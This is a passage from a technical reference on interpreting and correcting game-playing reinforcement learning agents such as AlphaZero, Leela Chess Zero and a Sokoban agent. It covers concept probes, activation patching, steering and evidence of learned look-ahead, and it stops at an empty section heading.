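# Using knowledge of learned plans and concepts to correct game-playing reinforcement learning agents

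## The agents, their networks and what it means to correct an error

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. In chess, Go and similar games, this has produced players far stronger than any human. Training changes a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that uses millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) to turn a board position into a preference among moves. Because nobody writes the chess or Go knowledge into those weights by hand, there is no faulty rule to find and rewrite when the player makes a mistake, and the usual remedy is more training.

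Since the early 2020s, researchers have been able to read part of what these networks compute. In the activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing a position, they have found ideas that a chess player would recognise and, in some agents, moves that the agent will make several turns later. In theory, this offers another way to correct errors. If a chess engine rejects a winning sacrifice, someone who can read its network might be able to find where the calculation went wrong and correct that mistake without changing the rest of the engine's play.

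### How an AlphaZero-style agent picks a move

Most of the agents discussed here are built and trained like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go with no game knowledge beyond the rules. Its network, with weights $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy head, loosely called the policy network, produces the vector $\mathbf{p}$, which gives each legal move a probability. The value head produces $v$, an estimate of the game's result from that position, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss.

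One could stop there and play the move with the highest probability. AlphaZero instead hands both outputs to a separate program, a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores future positions before it commits to a move. Each round of the search starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that the chess engine Leela uses for each step of the walk, a close relative of AlphaZero's. From position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

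$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average evaluation of everything explored so far below the move, $P_a$ is the policy's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of visits to it, $n$ is the total number of visits to all legal moves in the position, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have led to good evaluations, and the second favours moves with a high probability and few visits. For an unvisited move with a probability of 2%, the second term is one twentieth as large as for an unvisited move with 40%, so the search may take a long time to explore a good move to which the policy gives a low probability.

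When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the value back up the path, flipping its sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. It scores checkmates and draws by rule exactly, without using the network. When the search budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy limits the breadth of the search and the value function limits its depth.

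Training uses the same machinery. AlphaZero plays against itself, with 800 rounds of search per move and some random noise in the starting probabilities so that unpopular moves also get a trial. For every position it stores the share of visits that each move received, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result of the game, $z$. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

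The first term is the error in the value head's forecast. The second is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the visit shares, and the third keeps the weights from growing large. The improved network guides the next batch of games, which supply new targets for further training. In chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games.

The policy learns to produce in one pass the moves that the search took hundreds of evaluations to find. If the policy misjudges a position that comes up often in self-play, the search will usually find the better move, and the next round of training will pull the policy towards it. A mistake in a kind of position that self-play rarely produces gets no such correction, so it can persist even in a very strong network.

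### Errors of the network and errors of the engine

"The engine played a bad move" can mean either that the network without search ranks a bad move first, or that the whole engine still chooses one after searching.

Search corrects many of the network's errors. Silver and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo tree search suits a fallible network because it averages many evaluations, so errors in different directions tend to cancel. The older alpha-beta method assumes best play by both sides and keeps only the extreme evaluations, so it passes the largest error up to the root of the search tree. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the first choice of Leela's network is wrong, although an intermediate layer had ranked the right move first. With a budget of one node (one evaluated position), the engine plays the network's choice and solves none of them. With 8 nodes it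 plays the right first move in 53.7% of the puzzles, with 128 in 92.0% and with 2,048 in 99.1%. For somebody who uses the full engine with a few seconds per move, most of these errors only add a little search time. They remain in the network, though, and reappear when the budget shrinks.

Errors of the value head are harder for the search to correct, because it relies on the value head alone to judge unfinished lines. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, it missed the solution in 49 of them, and the engine Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in every one. In most of the 49, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. Averaging the evaluations along a line does not correct them if they all err in the same direction.

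Anyone who claims to have corrected an engine therefore has to say which part of it they corrected. Correcting the policy may make no visible difference when search is on, and it could even do harm by steering the search away from good moves in other positions. Most interpretability research studies the network without search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, for instance, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) deliberately set the tree search aside to study what they call the intuitive side of the program's play. If a report of a fix does not give a search budget, the fix is probably of the network alone.

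### Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and a Sokoban agent

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that began as a re-implementation of AlphaZero's chess player. Its newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and they process the board's 64 squares as 64 separate units, so researchers can examine what the network represents about a particular square. The version that Sandmann and colleagues study has 15 layers and about 95 million weights, and its value head gives separate probabilities for win, draw and loss. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the square-by-square design added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength (a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%) and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, for years the dominant engine.

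KataGo is a Go program that, according to Wu (2019) in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, learned with about a fiftieth of the computation that comparable programs had needed. It has extra outputs that predict, among other things, the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. These outputs speed up training but are not used to choose moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program of its time and targets it for that reason. Strong Go programs turn out to misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones.

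Sokoban is a single-player puzzle in which a warehouse keeper must move every box on a grid onto a target square. The keeper can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck and the level is lost. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.01 for each step. The network had no built-in tree search or model of the rules. Training made an action more likely when it led to a higher total reward than the network's value output had predicted.

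Their architecture is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM layer keeps a small memory for every square of the grid and updates it from the contents of that square and its neighbours. DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each move, for nine sequential updates, and the memory carries over to the next move. A final small network turns the memory into action probabilities and a value. Because each update looks only at neighbouring squares, detailed information spreads across the board gradually, although a pooling step lets summaries travel faster. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set. The network's output determines the agent's moves directly, so an error in the network is an error in the agent, and correcting the network corrects the agent.

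### Tools for reading and changing a network

McGrath and colleagues define a *concept* as any function that assigns a number to a position. The bishop pair, for example, is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as king safety and mobility, take a range of values. To find out whether a network represents a concept, a researcher can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the concept from the activations $\mathbf{z}$ of one layer. In the simplest form the prediction is $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z} + b$, with $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ fitted to many positions. If the probe correctly predicts the bishop pair in positions that were not used to fit it, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

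A *plan representation* encodes moves that the agent will make later and that influence its present choice. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a DRC agent, where a high activation on a square means, for example, that a box there will later move right. *Look-ahead* is computation inside the network that uses future moves to choose the present one, as when a chess network picks a queen sacrifice because it leads to a rook mate two moves later. Tree search also looks ahead, but outside the network.

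To show that the network uses a representation, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes. *Activation patching* copies activations from one input into the processing of another. For example, a researcher can run a chess network on a position and on the same position with one pawn missing, then copy the activations of a single square from the second run into the first. If the probability of the best move falls sharply, that square carried information that the choice depends on. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting to zero the link that passes information from the mating square to the square of the first move, to test whether the network still prefers the mating line.

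Patching and ablation are mostly diagnostic tools, but the other two interventions could serve as corrections. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Sandmann and colleagues used it to make Leela's policy give less weight to the opponent's threats. A *weight edit* permanently changes selected weights without ordinary training. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend planned paths in the Sokoban agent by 1.4, and the agent, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. (They call this "weight steering", but it is a weight edit by the definitions used here.) In their basic form, both interventions affect every position the network processes, including those where nothing was wrong.

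### Three tests of a correction

The obvious test of a correction is whether it removes the *target error*, so that the agent now plays a good move in the position where it went wrong. Any good move counts, even if the person making the repair had a different one in mind. For an engine with search, the result holds only for a stated search budget. This test alone is very easy to pass, because a programmer can attach a list of exceptions to the engine, with an entry for this exact position, without changing the network.

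Such a list fails the next test, which is whether *related errors* have gone too. These are other positions in which the agent goes wrong for the same reason. If a Go program loses because it misjudges a ring-shaped group in one corner, a real correction should still work when the ring is larger, lies in the middle of the board or belongs to the other colour. Related errors can be hard to identify because the shared reason lies inside the network. Positions that look alike on the board can go wrong for different reasons, and sacrifices with nothing visible in common may fail because of the same component. A good internal diagnosis should help here, because it can be used to predict which other positions will improve, and anyone can then check the prediction on positions that were not used to design the repair.

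The last test is whether the correction leaves the rest of the agent's play intact. *Collateral damage* is worse play in positions that the correction was not meant to affect, and a *regression* is a single position that the agent handled correctly before the correction and wrongly after it. An unchanged overall win rate is weak evidence that there was no collateral damage, because an edit that makes a chess network play more aggressively might lead it to find fifty sacrifices it used to miss and to misplay fifty quiet endgames it used to handle correctly, leaving the win rate the same.

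The demands conflict. The exception list does no damage because it affects only one position, but a repair broad enough to correct all the related errors has more chances to disturb something else. How well any method works depends a good deal on whether the faulty computation is separate from the sound ones in the network, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

### Five causes of a bad move

Unlike further training on the failures, an internal repair requires a theory of what went wrong, because the same bad move can have quite different causes. The following classification of these causes is this reference's own, made for comparing repairs. The declined sacrifice is the example throughout.

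*The network may not represent the relevant feature.* Suppose the sacrifice works only because a defending knight is pinned to its king, and nothing in the activations distinguishes pinned knights from free ones. A probe that fails at every layer would suggest this but not prove it, since a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. If the feature is missing, there is nothing to steer and no obvious weight to edit. The network has to learn the feature by training on positions where it matters, perhaps with an extra output that predicts it (as KataGo has for ownership) or with more network capacity.

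Alternatively, *the network represents the feature but misjudges its value*. For example, it may represent the enemy king's exposure but give it too little weight. The 49 puzzles in which Leela's value head mostly evaluated a winning position as lost may be examples, although a wrong evaluation alone does not show that the network represented the feature. The repair would adjust the connection between the feature and the value or policy head, either with a small weight edit or by training only that connection. However, king exposure matters in many positions, and the adjustment would affect the network's output in all of them.

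A third possibility is that *the network computes the right answer and then overrides it*. Sandmann and colleagues report this for Leela, where late layers favour safe moves over winning sacrifices that earlier layers had already ranked first. Such a network does not need to be taught the right move. The repair has to weaken whatever causes the override, but only in positions where the override is wrong. Limiting it to those positions is difficult, since a preference for safe moves presumably survived training because it is right most of the time.

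Sometimes *the network's internal planning has too few steps or too little reach*. The mate exists but lies further ahead than the available layers can work out. Extra computation is the natural remedy. Guez and colleagues made their trained Sokoban agents wait for up to ten steps before the first move, with the board unchanged, and the agents did about 5% better on levels of medium difficulty. In the 40-by-40 level, the problem was limited reach, and strengthening the path-extending weights was enough to fix it. A chess engine has the cruder option of using tree search to look further ahead than the network can.

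Finally, *the agent may pursue the wrong goal*. If all the targets in a Sokoban agent's training levels were along the walls, the agent might learn to push boxes to walls rather than to targets. It could do this skilfully and still fail when a target is in the middle of the floor. Better planning would only get the boxes to the walls more efficiently. A repair has to change the goal the agent plans towards, either by redirecting its internal representation of the goal or by changing the rewards or training levels so that pushing boxes to walls no longer earns the same reward as pushing them to targets.

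Designers can also give an agent the wrong goal. AlphaZero's training scores every win as +1, whether it takes ten moves or sixty, so an engine that shuffles its pieces about in a won endgame is doing nothing wrong by that standard, even if the moves look bad to a spectator. To help separate faults in the goal from faults in the network, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the position and checked which move it would have set as the target. If the target is the bad move, training the network to match it more closely will not help. Leela can address slow wins without changing the policy or value head. Another output estimates how many moves remain, and the search can add a small bonus for the shorter win.

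## Probing AlphaZero and Hex networks for human concepts

When a chess network fails to play a winning sacrifice, a probe is the easiest way to find out whether the network lacks the relevant feature or represents it but evaluates it incorrectly. However, a good probe score is far from enough to diagnose the error.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probing for a concept requires an exact value for it in every position. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function scores a position by adding up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They programmed 116 more, including whether a side has a pinned knight and whether the opponent threatens mate in one. They then computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for positions from 100,000 human games.

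The main body of the network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. With that many inputs and at most 100,000 training positions, an unrestricted probe could fit accidental patterns, so they chose the probe's weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

where $c_n$ is the concept's value in position $n$. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, drives most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to predict the concept from a small fraction of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the probe's output into a probability.

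They scored each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For concepts with a range of values, the score is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. As controls, they trained some probes directly on the board encoding, to see what the network's processing adds, and others to predict random numbers. Because the network cannot create information about a position that the board did not already contain, a rising score means that the information has become easier for a simple probe to read.

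They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved over a million training steps, which gives a map of where and when each concept becomes readable. Stockfish's total score was almost unreadable for the first 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, probes predicted it with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, while the network was also rapidly adopting standard openings, and a second training run gave much the same picture. The score for mate threats kept rising through the layers. Because a mate threat depends on what the opponent could do next, McGrath and colleagues infer that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search. (Later work on Leela tests for longer look-ahead with interventions.)

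Other concepts never became readable. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's bishop had a low score even at its peak, and most of the failures concerned pawns. The penalty may be the cause, because it limits the probe to a few activations, and such a probe may miss information about many pawns spread over many squares.

In well-trained networks, linear probes detected threats and the difference in piece counts best in an early layer and much less well in later layers. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe misses. Either way, someone probing only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had never computed the threats. Steering along a "threats" direction in a late layer would probably do little, because by then the network has already used the threats to compute something else.

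McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 outliers where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function does not need to account for such a capture, because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network does need to account for it. The probe was apparently measuring a related quantity that usually agrees with Stockfish's score but also reflects the threat to the queen.

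### Which concepts predict the value output

A readable concept need not affect the evaluation. To see which concepts go with AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted

$$\hat v=\tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}+b\right)$$

to the output of the value head, where $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept values and the function $\tanh$ keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the fitted weights approached the piece values that beginners learn, after about 128,000 training steps. With six of Stockfish's broader concepts, material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Space (room for the minor pieces in the centre) gained a small weight late in training.

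The games are consistent with this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw any other results. In his view, the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material in complex exchanges, and the 64,000-step version improved on the 32,000-step version mainly in king safety.

The regression is useful to someone who suspects that an engine overvalues material, but it does not show where to intervene. Its inputs are facts about the board, not activations, so it cannot show that the value head relies on the representation that a probe found. A large weight on mobility also does not prove that mobility itself raises the evaluation, since the side with the more mobile pieces often has other advantages too.

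### Hex: adding a test of play

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. One tries to connect top to bottom and the other left to right, and a draw is impossible. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9-by-9 board and paired each probe for a concept with a test of whether the agent acts on that concept.

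The nine concepts are patterns from guides for human players. In a *bridge*, for example, two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe. A *dead cell* is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. A *captured cell* is an empty cell that effectively belongs to one player already, so neither player gains by filling it.

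For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. A probe might learn to recognise the pattern without using anything the network had learned, so they also trained a control probe. They applied one fixed shuffle to the cells of every board, passed the shuffled boards through the network and trained the control probe on the result. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the arrangement means nothing in Hex. They subtracted the control's accuracy from the real probe's and called the difference *selectivity*. Probes easily detected ladders, in which one player chases the other along an edge, but selectivity was low. They suggest that ladders near an edge have so few possible arrangements that a probe can learn them without relying on the network's knowledge.

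For most concepts, the test of play used 100 boards on which the agent wins if it makes the moves the concept requires and loses otherwise. For dead and captured cells, the agent played on against itself and failed if it ever filled such a cell. By the end of training, the agent could use the bridge and the other connecting patterns to win. But there were a couple of mismatches between representing a concept and using it.

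The agent's play began to improve before its probe scores did. Its tree search found the right replies before the network's layers encoded the patterns in a form the probes could detect. The network acquired the patterns later by training on the search's choices. The policy network alone also passed the tests later than the search did. Someone correcting an agent who tests it only with search on could easily assume the network had learned a concept when it had not.

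The other was dead and captured cells, which the agent still filled in 25% of the tests at the end of training. Probes also detected these concepts less well than the others. Filling these cells may not be an error, because the agent, like AlphaZero in chess, gains nothing by winning quickly. In one won position, where nearly every move had a value above 0.98, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. It also scored lower on the connecting patterns when other moves would win as well. Teaching the agent to avoid dead cells might therefore make its play look better without helping it win more games.

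Lovering and colleagues point out that all their forced boards involve stopping an opponent who is about to win. An agent with a general habit of blocking might pass several of the tests, although the scores differed somewhat between concepts.

For repair, the bigger gap is that they compared averages across boards and did not check whether the agent misplays a particular board because its network misrepresents the concept there. For diagnosis, it would be useful to compare the probe's accuracy on boards where the agent fails to complete a bridge with its accuracy on boards the agent plays correctly. If the probe detects the bridge equally well on both, the fault is probably downstream of the representation. If it misses the bridge mainly on the failures, training the network to recognise bridges looks more promising.

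### Concepts that nobody had listed

A fault might also involve a concept that is on no human list. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rejects. If the search prefers one line because it increases, say, the activity of the rooks, then some direction in the activations should score higher along that line. They look for a sparse vector $\mathbf{v}$ that solves

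$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ are the activations of one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line and of a rejected line. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. As printed, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint, so the method needs a margin or some other condition to rule it out. Each preferred line supplies many constraints, because the search rejects alternatives at several depths.

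The rejected lines had to be clearly worse by the search's evaluations or visit counts, so that the vector would not describe an arbitrary choice. Schut and colleagues used starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different best moves. Before searching for new concepts, they tried a simpler form of the method on labelled concepts. On test data, the constraints held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 76% of the time for concepts from Stockfish.

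Most of the vectors from the search for new concepts represent familiar concepts or apply to a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was teachable. They used the vector to collect example positions, trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of them, and counted how often the two chose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They picked as the student the latest version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of cases, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

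For the concepts that passed, students trained on the examples improved much more on the held-out examples than students trained on random positions. The training took fifty passes over a small set, and Schut and colleagues estimate that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs to achieve the same result.

This is good evidence that a concept vector carries usable knowledge. If the vector had grouped the positions by accident, practice on some of them would not have helped with the others more than random practice did. But the student learns from positions and moves and never receives the vector, so the test does not show that AlphaZero's own choice of move depends on that direction in its activations.

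That may not matter for retraining. Someone with a vector for an idea that an engine misses could use the vector to collect hundreds of positions that need the idea, then train the engine on them. The students also improved on random positions, though less than on the examples, so the narrow training did not make them worse on average. However, they were early versions with plenty left to learn, and a finished engine has more skill to lose.

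The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if directions from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than directions from its activations on the human games. This removed a further 27.1%, so about 17 of every thousand initial candidates would pass both filters. "Novel" here means uncommon in human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a grandmaster may already know the idea.

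The grandmasters Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. The percentages below are as reported, and the counts in brackets are calculated from the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
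|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. No control group studied other positions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which the grandmasters sometimes considered before choosing another.

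Success also did not require a precise statement of the concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, before retreating the bishop to its natural square. The grandmaster moved the bishop to the natural square at once. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, with tactical elements, which could fit much of chess. Someone repairing an agent could not tell from that description which positions an edit along the vector will affect, but the vector's score on those positions is a better guide.

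### From decodable to used, and from used to safe to change

A probe might predict king exposure almost perfectly from layer 12 of a chess network that keeps declining sacrifices. This accuracy does not establish that the probe has found king exposure rather than something correlated with it, that the network uses king exposure to choose its moves, or that changing the layer would do more good than harm. One needs to know all three before editing it.

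The probe may have detected something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. In human games, exposed kings tend to come with missing pawns and open files, so a probe meant to detect exposed kings could score well by detecting open files. Testing on new positions from the same kind of games would not reveal this, because the correlation holds there too. One could construct positions that separate the two, but some concepts are logically linked. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. If the queen moves off the line to avoid capture, the king is in check, so no change to the board can make "the opponent can capture the queen" false without changing something else.

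A probe may also compute the concept itself rather than read it from the network's activations. Controls such as the shuffled Hex boards catch some of these cases, and a small, sparse probe is less able to do this. But a weaker probe also misses more of the concepts the network does represent, as the pawn concepts suggest. Anyone using probes to correct an agent therefore has to choose between risking false detections and risking missed concepts.

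The network may also encode information without using it to choose a move. AlphaZero's later layers still encode where the pieces stand, because the policy needs this to assign probability to legal moves. Some activations track a pair of opposing central pawns through all 20 layers. A probe could find those pawns in any layer, even when the choice of move has nothing to do with the centre.

Schut and colleagues tested for use by changing the activations on labelled strategic themes, each with 100 puzzles. They replaced the activations $\mathbf{z}$ with

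$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change and $\beta$ the relative size of the added vector. With suitable settings, the policy solved more of the theme's puzzles, and the vectors that had done best on held-out data helped most. This is causal evidence.

This evidence is somewhat confounded because the best value of $\beta$ was 0.01. At $\alpha=0.1$, the formula shrinks the original activations by a tenth and adds a vector a thousandth of their length. The shrinking alone might change some moves. The advantage of the better vectors suggests that direction matters, and a comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much.

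Even when the network does use a concept, the probe's weights can be a poor vector to steer with. Here is an invented layer with two activations, which stores king exposure $a$ and material advantage $m$ as

$$\mathbf{z}=a\,(1,\,0)+m\,(0.6,\,0.8)$$

The two directions overlap. A probe with weights $(1,\,-0.75)$ recovers $a$ exactly, because the contributions of $m$ cancel. Now use the same weights as a steering vector and add them to the activations. Since

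$$(1,\,-0.75)\approx 1.56\,(1,\,0)-0.94\,(0.6,\,0.8)$$

the result is the activations of a position with 1.56 more king exposure and 0.94 less material. The probe was perfect, yet steering with it changed a concept that nobody meant to touch. Adding $(1,\,0)$ would have changed exposure alone, but the probe does not supply that vector. A real layer has thousands of activations, but it also has to store far more than two concepts.

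Even a change along the right direction can harm other decisions, such as when to castle or trade queens. A large change may also produce activations that no real position would, and McGrath and colleagues warn that the later layers could then compute something incoherent. Schut and colleagues report gains on puzzles for the theme they amplified. Before treating such a vector as a repair, one would also want the policy's score on ordinary positions where the theme plays no part, with the vector applied at the same strength.

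## Tests of look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Probes for mate threats suggested that AlphaZero's network looks at least one move ahead, but they could not show that its choice of move depends on this. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for this dependence in Leela's policy network by changing its activations. They switched off the tree search, so the network chose each move in a single pass. The network is strong even without search. A bot that uses only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

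Strong play alone does not prove that a network looks ahead. A network could learn from the geometry of the board that a knight attacking two pieces is usually well placed, without computing the capture that follows. Jenner and colleagues therefore needed positions where such rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough.

### Choosing the puzzles

The tests started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the solver's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the solver's follow-up.

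To remove easy puzzles, they discarded any in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, assigned a probability above 10% to any of the solver's moves. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela assigned at least 50% to each of the solver's moves and the weak network assigned at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that each puzzle had one clear line. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

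The tests use only puzzles that Leela solves, for a practical reason. They check for a representation of one particular line of play, and when Leela fails a puzzle, nobody knows which of the many wrong lines its network might represent.

Activation patching also needs a second, slightly different position for every puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept candidates that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. (The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) They also dropped candidates that were much better for the solver than the original position, since these tend to contain a different winning move. From the rest, they picked the one that least changed the weak network's move probabilities.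 A change that spoils the combination for Leela but barely affects the weak network probably matters for a reason that is hard to see without calculating.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, White checks the king on h8 by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The mate only works if h6 is empty, and the altered position differs on that square, so a piece or pawn there must be blocking the rook's check.

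Jenner and colleagues patched the activations of one square in one layer at a time from the altered position into the original, and measured how far the log odds of the knight move fell. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers it came from g6, because Leela computes a move's score from the final activations of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

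The importance of h4 is notable because an obstacle on h6 matters to that square only if a rook is going to give check from h4, and no rook is there yet.

The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 37%.

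### The link back to the first move

For the mate on h4 to influence the choice of a knight move to g6, information has to get from h4 to g6. Transformers pass information between squares through *attention heads*. For each ordered pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per board position.

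Patching the 360 heads one at a time showed that head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, where a fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect.

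Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Each head's weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked information flowing out of its landing square in the rook heads only, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook move but had trouble using its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same links in heads for other types of piece had little effect.

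They also trained a probe to read the third move, with the same mathematical form as an attention weight:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $\mathbf{h}_y$ is the vector of activations for square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are fitted. The probe is called bilinear because it multiplies the activations of two squares. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

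The random network is a fairly weak control. Someone who knows that White is about to sacrifice on g6 can often guess the follow-up from the board, but a probe can't easily read the board from a random network's activations. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a stronger control on a different kind of chess network, an image generator that draws its move on a picture of the board. Probes on the generator's activations predicted both the reply and the follow-up better than probes given the board and the true first move. For Leela, the patching and ablation results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the probe's 92% accuracy.

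In the published version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report that the results also hold for Leela's value head, probably because it shares most of the network with the policy head. Repairing the look-ahead mechanism would therefore probably change position evaluations as well as move choices.

### Longer lines and rival moves

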